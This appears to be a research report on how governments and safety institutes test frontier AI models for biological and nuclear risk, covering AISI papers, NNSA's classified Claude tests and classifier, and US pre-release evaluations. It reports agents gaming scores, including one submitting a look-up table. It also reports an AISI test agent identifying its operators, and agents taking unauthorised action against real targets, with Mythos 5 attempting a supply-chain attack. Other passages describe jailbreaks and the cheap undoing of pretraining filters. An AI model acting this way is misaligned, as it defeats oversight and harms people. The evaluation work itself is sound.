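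Part of the imbalance is easy to justify. When network defenders learn what models can exploit, they can look for the flaw and repair it within days, and AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on advice for defenders. Protecting people against a new infectious agent can take months or years. Hacking tests can also use practice puzzles that are safe to describe, while a realistic biological question may itself be hazardous.

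These arguments apply less well to scores. The hacking posts show that AISI can name a company's model and still keep the company's cooperation. AISI may have decided that publicly ranking models by their usefulness in biology would tell an attacker which one to choose, which is a reasonable concern, especially for models that people can download and keep. But that doesn't explain why AISI left out the number of participants or the comparison group's success rate, since neither would help anyone choose a model or make a virus. AISI already publishes expert baselines for its question sets, so releasing the equivalent figures for its uplift studies would be a small change.

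The two October papers concern specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, and do not measure how much a chatbot helps an attacker. The first, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which AISI wrote with SecureBio, tested whether a coding agent could rebuild such a tool from a published description. This matters because some developers keep a tool private to prevent misuse but still publish a paper about it. The agents had the training data, either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, and 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access.

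The agents did well on the two simpler tools. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score on ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein-design tool, when given the full paper, and 101% when given only the abstract. All four agents roughly matched a private molecule-design tool, which the researchers left unnamed for commercial reasons. An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. Each tool was scored on one narrow measure, and the agents could tune their work to it, so a higher score does not necessarily mean they built a better tool. They may also have remembered published code from their training.

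No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it based on the scores, but had submitted a look-up table of known protein structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues discovered this by comparing the submitted designs with a public database.

The second paper tested a safeguard for openly downloadable biological models. Developers sometimes remove data on viruses before training, hoping to make the model poor at dangerous tasks but good at everything else. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes with and without such data. In the larger models, filtering clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and barely affected other abilities. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but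 filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered ones (95% interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

Further training on the missing data undid this protection and restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing time even with the largest model. That figure assumes that the person already has the data and knows how to train a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), written with AISI staff, had presented the same approach as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into language models. The approach resists tampering better than safeguards added after training, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing it in the earlier study's model would also cost less than $100.

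AISI probably found these papers easier to publish than its tests of chatbots. The papers concern safeguards that any developer might rely on, and developers will keep relying on a weak one unless someone tells them it is weak.

### Securing the tests

Keeping results private achieves little if the test system leaks. AISI holds private question sets, sometimes has access to models with reduced protections, and gives some agents tools that can access the internet. In April 2026 it described an experiment that placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

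On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents in that test had open internet access and that some of their safety filters were off. AISI found that the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

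On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and of "the work that remains". The incident arose from hacking tests, but the same precautions matter for biology because biological evaluators also test models with reduced safeguards, which are less likely to refuse harmful actions. If an agent running on such a model could reach both the private questions and the internet, it might release the material that AISI's publication rules are meant to protect.

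## Classified nuclear tests of Claude and whether they fit biology, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024, the US government's nuclear specialists began testing Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top secret computing environment. They had to guard against leaks from the start because even their questions to a model could reveal weapons secrets. The tests did not look for biological dangers, but they are probably the best-documented case of a US agency testing a frontier model in a classified setting, and Anthropic has offered them as a template for other fields.

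### How NNSA tested Claude

NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency within the Energy Department, first tested Claude 3 Sonnet. Its pilot programme then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June 2024, and ran until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA appears to have tested both models after they were public, too late for the results to affect their release.

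Anthropic brought the model in through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Running a copy of a model inside a closed government environment keeps the questions and answers there, whereas the ordinary Claude service would send them through servers outside the government's control. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

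NNSA staff questioned Claude, looking for ways someone could use it to help make a weapon. Outsiders can also ask a chatbot about weapons physics, but they have trouble telling a useful answer from a plausible wrong one. People who know real designs can tell the difference, but they generally can't discuss the answer outside a secure facility. Under US law, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, so even a correct answer Claude reached by its own reasoning might have counted as secret.

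Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, though it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public therefore doesn't know how many questions NNSA asked, how Claude answered, or whether the staff thought the answers would help a weapons maker. When Anthropic described the project in 2025, it also didn't say whether NNSA had a model with reduced safeguards. If NNSA didn't have one, refusals may have hidden much of the information Claude could have provided.

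### Turning secret knowledge into a filter

After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together. In August 2025 Anthropic announced the result, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign ones.

NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, meaning signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share it with Anthropic's team. An indicator can help protect a secret without containing it. For example, a hypothetical instruction to flag anyone who asks for the dimensions of a warhead's components doesn't give the dimensions.

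Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, because NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. NNSA provided example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that a spokesperson put the number at over 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

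This procedure let NNSA say what was dangerous without explaining why, but it also meant Anthropic couldn't check the agency's judgement. If NNSA left a subject off the list because even naming it would reveal a secret, the classifier couldn't learn to detect it, and test prompts based on NNSA's examples would be unlikely to expose the gap.

### What the published rates mean

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but was later corrected.

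About 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, because every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the errors were 3.8% of all prompts but 5.2% of the harmful ones (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). If the test used roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Getting all 80 right is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to nearly 4%, even if real conversations are just like the artificial ones.

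The overall accuracy figure is even less informative, because it depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, accuracy would have been 99.5% if only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful.

The detection rate applies to prompts derived from NNSA's idea of a harmful query. Anthropic published no separate figure for queries disguised to get past the classifier, which a serious adversary would presumably try. However, designing a weapon would take many conversations, and each would be another chance to detect the misuse. Neither rate measures how dangerous Claude is, because the classifier could score just as well on prompts sent to a model with no useful knowledge of weapons.

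When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition". The company said the classifier performed well on this traffic but gave no rates. It acknowledged that real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test data. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier produced false positives by flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to show that they were harmless.

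The successful detections that Anthropic described were of prompts from its own employees. These red-teamers did not know about the classifier and were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work. This was a fair but limited blind test, because prompts written to be concerning probably resemble the artificial ones more than they resemble a careful weapons maker's questions.

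### Five steps, tried on biology

Anthropic wrote that the partnership "can be replicated in other national security domains". It didn't name biology, but biology is an obvious candidate. Anthropic had earlier reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that its models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, though it judged that they did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security.

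The nuclear project can be reduced to five steps:

1. The government hosts the model in a secure environment.
2. Experts with security clearances question it.
3. Their agency draws up a list of indicators that contains no classified details.
4. The company builds a safeguard from the list and tests it.
5. The company shares the approach with other developers.

Secure hosting is the easiest of these to carry over to biology, because the same computers can run the same model whatever the subject. The government's facilities have also improved. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud environment with AWS for secret nuclear weapons data. A spokesperson said it was the first cloud authorised agency-wide for such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. But NNSA set it up for its own work, and biologists from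 other departments would need clearances and permission to use it.

Much biological testing, including SecureBio's, doesn't require a top secret facility. If the government moved all biological testing into such facilities, it would shut out most of the people who can write the questions and mark the answers. Classified hosting makes sense mainly for tests that draw on intelligence about attackers or on secret technical records.

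Expert questioning is harder to reproduce for biology. NNSA is responsible for working weapons, so its staff can compare a model's answer with designs they know. No American agency has an equivalent role in biology, because the United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969 and later joined the treaty that bans such weapons. Its specialists now work on defence, scattered across several departments, the national laboratories and universities. They can ask good questions, but often nobody can be sure a laboratory method works until someone tries it.

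Carrying out a dangerous biological test could look like weapons development. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake classified biological tests for offensive work. It also gave the National Nuclear Security Administration a detailed nuclear testing task, but for biology it asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project.

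### Can anyone write the list?

The indicators are the central part of the nuclear project and the part that fits biology worst. Reactor engineers and weapons designers use the same physics, but few people outside a weapons laboratory have a legitimate reason to ask in detail how to build a warhead. Biology has no such clear boundary, so a list of suspicious techniques would flag much of the profession. Medical researchers routinely grow cells and design plasmids, both of which evaluators use as test tasks.

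A biological list would have to rely on other signs, such as the organism involved, an unusual combination of requests, or an attempt to evade controls on materials. These are harder to define, and a user can hide some of them by spreading questions over several accounts. Most of the underlying knowledge is also published, so a molecular biology method that appears in a conversation usually shows only that someone has read the paper, whereas a classified nuclear detail is itself a warning sign.

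The National Academies committee doubted that officials could tell in advance which biological data to protect. The same doubt applies to indicators, but less strongly, because an agency can revise a list of indicators every month, while it can't recall a dataset that people have already downloaded.

Some biological knowledge is secret too, however, and this is probably the best reason for bringing classified knowledge into biological testing. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public about past attempts to get biological weapons, and old weapons programmes left technical records that governments have never fully released. This knowledge could help pick out the few methods that deserve attention from the thousands that have been published, many of which would fail in an attacker's hands. A company working from textbooks has to guess which methods matter, and will probably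 guess broadly to be safe. A government list could therefore make a biological filter more precise and spare legitimate scientists some false alarms.

It is uncertain how much such knowledge would help. The American programme ended before genetic engineering existed, and the government's knowledge of the later Soviet programme is largely second-hand. Threat intelligence is more current, but it covers the few groups agencies have noticed, and a lone attacker with a chatbot may not resemble any of them.

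It would also be harder to remove the secrets from a biological version of the list. NNSA could share its list because it kept out classified content, and someone who learned that the agency worries about questions on warhead dimensions would still not know the dimensions. A biological agency's list might be secret even if every method on it had been published, because readers would learn which methods the government considers workable and could then look them up.

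The agency would then have to choose between a vague list, which flags too much, and an exact one that few company employees could see. It could arrange security clearances for a few engineers at each developer, but that would be slow and would exclude developers whose staff can't get clearances, including most foreign ones.

### The cost of errors

A similar safeguard for biology would not be very hard to build technically. Developers already filter biological requests, and a biological agency and a company could exchange artificial prompts as NNSA and Anthropic did. The difficulty is that far more harmless conversations involve biology. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, while biology includes a large part of medicine, agriculture and education. All the figures in this table except the detection rate are invented. They show what happens when the same classifier screens a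 hundred times as many innocent users.

| | Nuclear | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations on the subject | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful ones caught, at 94.8% | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless ones flagged, at 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Flags to review for each harmful conversation found | about 2 | about 106 |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a test of 80 harmless prompts would have had about a 45% chance of producing no false positives. A small team could read every nuclear flag, but for biology the company would need far more reviewers or would have to let the software block people without review.

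Many of those people would be doing useful work, some of them for the government. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use Claude in early 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A refusal during an outbreak investigation might seriously hinder such a user's work, while a flag that nobody acts on would not affect it.

Extra context would also settle fewer cases in biology than it did for the nuclear classifier. A reviewer can quickly see that a nuclear question is about the news, but a legitimate project on a dangerous organism may look much like a harmful one, even to an expert who reads the whole exchange. For example, PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes the research that Anthropic said it had blocked as work that "could have led to biological weapons", which is a much looser connection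 to a weapon than a request for a warhead design.

Missed conversations, like false alarms, are probably more harmful in biology than in the nuclear domain. Someone who gets nuclear advice past a filter still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Biological materials are generally easier to obtain, so fewer strong barriers remain if a filter fails. To be as useful as the nuclear classifier, a biological one would have to make fewer errors of both kinds, so it could not reduce false alarms by missing more conversations.

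The last step, sharing, also has limits. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. The Forum's nuclear risk group, described in *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, publishes material only after expert review, to avoid spreading dangerous information or drawing attention to it.

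Anthropic expected other developers to build their safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so they have one agency to approach. In biology, a developer might have to deal with several departments that disagree about what to flag. People who download a model and run it themselves can also leave out the classifier, and no agency can prevent that. This weakness applies to nuclear questions too, but it is more serious in fields where advice is a larger part of what an attacker lacks.

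### After the dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. On 5 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a "supply chain risk", as Fortune (2026) reported.

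NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's decision did not obviously apply to it. Anthropic argued that such a designation could legally affect only the use of Claude in military contracts. But the President's order also covered the Energy Department. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Those uses went well beyond the classifier. According to Axios, Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 staff.

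Anthropic had hoped to do more with the department. When Anthropic announced a partnership on the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI, it listed the nuclear classifier among their "past projects". This suggests that they had finished developing the classifier together before the dispute, though NNSA may still have been testing new models.

It is unclear how the review ended, or whether NNSA still tests Claude. The dispute did not end all of Anthropic's classified work with the government. In June 2026, an unnamed official said that the company had worked with intelligence agencies and used its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That exercise used a model to test computer systems,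 so it is not evidence about nuclear testing of the model itself.

Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier without NNSA, since its own staff built it. But the company would have nobody with the same knowledge to update the indicators or check the labels when a more capable model raises questions the original list did not cover.

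## The first US pre-release tests, the national laboratories and the defense agencies, 2024

NNSA appears to have tested Claude only after Anthropic released it. On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let it test their major new models before release. The agreements gave officials access that Biden's order had not, though only with the companies' consent.

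### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, US AISI would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and would research with each company how to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have stopped cooperating without penalty.

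NIST did not attach the memoranda to its announcement or say how long before a release US AISI would receive a model, whether it would get versions with reduced safeguards, or who would decide what to publish. The announcement alone therefore gives little idea of how thorough the tests could be, because an evaluator with a few days and an ordinary version can do far less than one with a month and a reduced-safeguard version. In practice, US AISI had "a limited period" with each of the first two models and told the company its initial findings before the release. NIST said in May 2026 that it had since renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

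Britain had started testing sooner. In April 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. The UK institute then tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, and passed its results to US AISI, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The post suggests that the British testers may have had only shallow access, because Anthropic mentioned techniques for getting answers the model would normally refuse to give but described them as internal. This is an inference from what Anthropic left out, but the worry is reasonable because users have much more time than evaluators to find ways past refusals.

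### Two models and five question sets

US AISI and UK AISI published joint reports on two models. The first report, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The second, on OpenAI's o1, covered the same subjects except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release.

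Each institute ran its own tests, including in biology, but only US AISI published biological results. Both reports state that the UK institute is "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. It chose five of the eight categories, which together contain 1,166 questions, and compared the models with PhD-level experts whom LAB-Bench's developers had tested.

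| Category | Questions | Subject | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the experts | o1 against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better | Weaker |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning multi-step work with recombinant DNA | Significantly weaker | Weaker on a single try, about equal by majority vote |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Understanding and correcting laboratory procedures | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
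| FigQA | 181 | Reading figures in research papers | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Reading tables in research papers | Similar | Similar |

US AISI considered the first three categories the most relevant to biological risk. For SeqQA and CloningScenarios, it let the models write and run Python code with standard software for handling DNA sequences, because the human experts had also used tools on those questions.

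The text of the reports gives no percentages for biology, so readers have to estimate the scores from bar charts. The institutes did report percentages for hacking, where o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%.

US AISI compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. It later compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. US AISI found Claude's performance on the questions comparable to that of the other models, according to NIST's summary of the first report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the o1 results in much the same way. On this evidence, neither release added much to what the public could already get from a chatbot.

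These results are now out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, calling the decision precautionary. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* listed a LAB-Bench subset as only one of six biological tests, alongside long virology tasks and virology questions that include images.

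### How much the test setup changed the scores

The reports still show how much a biological score can depend on the evaluator's choices. US AISI ran the questions with and without the Python tools. The tools raised Claude's score on the sequence questions from below the experts' to slightly above it, but made little or no difference on CloningScenarios.

On CloningScenarios, o1 scored below the experts with a single attempt at each question, but matched them when US AISI had it answer each question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. A real user could easily do the same. US AISI didn't try this on SeqQA because of the cost, since 20 attempts at 600 questions would have meant 12,000 runs for each model.

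CloningScenarios has only 33 questions, so its scores are imprecise. A score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. On SeqQA, which has 600 questions, the margin would be about four points. Although o1 matched the experts on CloningScenarios, it could therefore be considerably better or worse than they are at cloning.

US AISI made the models answer every question, but the human experts had been free to skip some. To make the comparison fairer, it assumed that the experts would have guessed at random on the questions they skipped, and it credited them with the score they could expect from guessing. For example, an expert who answered 80 of 100 four-option questions and got 72 right would have an adjusted score of 77%, because guessing would get about five of the other 20 right. Experts who had been forced to choose would probably have done better than chance,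 since people can often rule out an option or two.

US AISI also tested whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the SeqQA questions so that the models had to supply an answer instead of picking one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had been getting some questions right by elimination. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for the length of a DNA fragment when the answer key had 379. Such a small error would often be harmless in a laboratory, so the rewritten version probably understated the model's practical ability, though the multiple-choice version probably overstated it.

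Oddly, o1, the newer model, did worse against the experts on SeqQA than Claude had. The early version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their software to work around this, but acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. Some of the gap may therefore reflect faults in the test version rather than weaker ability in biology. In the Claude tests, the institutes had tuned their software particularly for Claude, which might have put the other models at a disadvantage.

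### How far public questions can go

All the biological results that US AISI published came from questions anyone could download. This had real advantages. Outsiders could repeat the tests, the human baseline already existed, and publishing the results revealed nothing hazardous. The questions concern ordinary research, so a model also has little reason to refuse them, and US AISI could get meaningful scores even without a reduced-safeguard model. (The version of o1 that it tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. The biology part of the Claude report doesn't specify what protections were in place.)

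The tests did not directly measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. US AISI noted in the Claude report that it had looked only at practical research tasks, not at knowledge of biological weapons or help with other "unequivocally risky activities". A model could do well on LAB-Bench while knowing little about dangerous pathogens, and one that did badly at LAB-Bench tasks such as reading figures could still give useful advice to someone trying to grow a virus.

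US AISI argued that multiple-choice tests are most informative when a model falls far short of trained experts. Once a model matches them, it argued, evaluators need other evidence, such as studies of people doing laboratory work. That seems right, but the o1 results make even low scores less reassuring. One shortfall disappeared when the model had 20 attempts instead of one, and better tools might have eliminated others. After the o1 tests, US AISI wrote that it remained "uncertain" how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risks.

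The UK institute withheld its findings from its own private biology questions, which might have revealed more about those risks. Its reasons are unclear. It published scores from 32 private hacking tasks in the same reports, so the questions being private doesn't alone explain the decision. Six months earlier, it had also published biological results for five models identified by colour names. The new reports differed because they named the model and used pre-release access. Either difference could have been the reason, or the institute may have found something in the results that it considered sensitive.

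None of the titles in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 announces these findings. AISI may have included the scores in its 2025 trends report, but readers can't tell because the report doesn't name the systems. OpenAI also left the results out of o1's system card, writing that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

The Claude report also described tests of safeguards. US AISI got past the model's built-in protections in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute routinely did so with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. The public therefore learned that people could get Claude to answer requests it was supposed to refuse, but not how useful its answers about biological weapons would have been.

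### The TRAINS Taskforce and the defense bodies

Biden's 2023 order had given no agency the job of combining the government's work on AI and biological weapons. On 20 November 2024, a day after the Claude report, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which would partly fill that gap. It would cover chemical and biological security, nuclear security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the founding members. The right-hand column below adds what the joint reports and NIST's summaries record about the members' part in the biological tests of Claude and o1.

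| Department | Bodies named as founding members | Recorded part in the two biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | US AISI, as chair | Ran the US tests |
| Energy | Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River national laboratories | None |
| Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; National Security Agency (NSA) | None; NSA experts helped with the hacking tests of o1 |
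| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Department experts helped test o1 |
| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health | Its experts helped test o1 |

NIST gave few details about the help with o1 and did not describe it as the taskforce's work, although all the departments that helped were members. Experts from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency read records of o1's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. The joint report contains no similar account of what the biologists did, so they may have read the model's answers closely or only advised on which questions to use.

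The taskforce's members planned to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks together and carry out joint red-teaming, but little has visibly come of these plans. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, says that participants now come from more than 10 agencies, but it mentions no completed benchmark or joint assessment. NIST has said that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This feedback could be valuable to a small centre with few biologists of its own, but outsiders cannot judge its value.

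We can infer even less about the individual laboratories from their membership in the taskforce. In December 2024, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced its two representatives, applied research psychologist Jessica Baweja and the head of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja saw the taskforce as a chance for safety experts to evaluate models before release. The laboratory did not report having tested any model for biological risk. Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge also joined, but the founding announcement doesn't attribute a biological test to any of them.

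The announcement does not name the two Pentagon bodies whose work is closest to the subject: the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, and the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which develops protection for troops against such weapons. This is weak evidence that they did nothing. Either might have taken part, because the list describes the Defense Department's members as "including" the two bodies it names, or might have tested models by itself without announcing it, perhaps in a classified setting. The joint reports and NIST's summaries document a defense role in testing for hacking, through the NSA, but none in testing for biology.

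### Los Alamos puts novices in a laboratory

US AISI had concluded that laboratory studies would be a better guide to risk than question sets. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, was already planning such a study with OpenAI. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the project in July and linked it to the role Biden's order gave the Energy Department's laboratories. Its team cited earlier work in which GPT-4 gave people "mild uplift" in finding information relevant to biological threats, but those experiments involved only written tasks.

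OpenAI (2024) said that both experts and novices would carry out standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o. The tasks would be safe ones chosen to stand in for more dangerous work. Participants would use the model's vision and a voice system that was not yet public, so a novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do instead of describing the problem in writing.

The results, published in December 2025, came from a much smaller study. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe how 10 laboratory employees spent about three days trying to put a supplied gene into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. None had experience of such work. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The study had no expert group.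 According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), OpenAI supplied models and advice on how they worked, while the laboratory designed the experiment and paid for the study from its own research programme.

The researchers dropped the voice and vision features after early trials, in which volunteers found them distracting and mostly relied on the text. The model also repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 largely solved these problems, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

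| | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Completed day three, and so the whole task at the first attempt | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 as stated, but 2 of 5 by the paper's own count of attempts |

At the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have given its users a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. The second attempts are harder to interpret because an expert first gave brief guidance to people who had got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistically significant results and called the results only "consistent with" uplift in skills. In its account that July,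 the laboratory had made the stronger claim that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The study was most useful for what it taught the researchers about designing such experiments. They wanted a task that almost nobody could finish without a model, because a model can't improve results much if the comparison group succeeds anyway. Their task was too easy by this standard, though the experts' help makes it hard to know by how much. They suggested making tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. They also recommended splitting tasks into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next and the researchers can see where a model helps.

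Their most debatable conclusion was that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much and the studies will usually be too small. They preferred detailed observation. Two months later, Hong and colleagues published a much larger randomised trial, which shows that a formal comparison is possible for those who can pay for it. But its tasks proved too hard, so the clearest signs of a benefit came from the intermediate steps. This supports the advice about segments more than the argument against hypothesis testing.

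The larger trial also partly supports the original plan for voice and vision. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggested that people may learn skills such as keeping samples sterile better from a demonstration than from text. OpenAI and Los Alamos may have been right that novices need to see a technique done and have their own work watched, but the model they tried was not yet good enough. The UK institute's later picture tests suggest that models have improved at this, so repeating the abandoned 2024 design might well produce a different result.

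## The October 2024 plan for classified biological evaluations

US AISI tested Claude and o1 on publicly available biology questions, which drew on no secret knowledge about weapons. On 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, President Biden signed a plan for tests that would draw on such knowledge. The plan is part of NSM-25, his national security memorandum on AI. Section 3.3 divides the testing of frontier models among agencies. Its instructions for classified biological testing are much weaker than those for hacking and nuclear weapons.

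### Who was to test what

The memorandum made US AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The institute was to build "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering biology, chemical weapons, hacking and the ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI would pass the finding to the developer, presumably so that companies didn't hear different things from different departments.

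By 22 April 2025, US AISI had to seek to test at least two models before their release and assess whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. Only o1 clearly counts towards the two, because the upgraded Claude was already public when Biden signed the memorandum. If US AISI completed the weapons assessment, it did not make the findings public.

The memorandum directed other agencies to build "enduring capabilities" for classified testing. It identified those agencies by referring to a subsection on hacking, nuclear and radiological risks. Biology and chemistry come in the next subsection, where the memorandum states generally that the government "shall advance classified evaluations". Read literally, the memorandum gave no agency a duty to build a lasting capability for classified biological tests.

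| | Hacking | Nuclear and radiological | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | National Security Agency | Energy, mainly through NNSA | Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI for the roadmap; Energy for the pilot |
| First deadline | 21 February 2025 (120 days) | 21 February 2025 (120 days) | 22 May 2025 (210 days) |
| What was due | A capability for rapid classified testing | An attempt to develop a capability for rapid testing, classified and unclassified | A roadmap for future classified evaluations |
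| Next dated step | None | First evaluation of a frontier model, by 22 April 2025 (180 days) | A pilot project able to support classified tests, by 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
| Regular report to the President | None of its own | Yearly, the first by 21 July 2025 | None of its own |

The plan also set detailed requirements for nuclear-risk testing by the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency needed automated tests, an interface for people to question a model, facilities that could handle secret weapons data, and the technical and legal means to bring in a company's model quickly. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve their performance. NNSA had been testing Claude since April 2024, so it presumably had some of this in place already.

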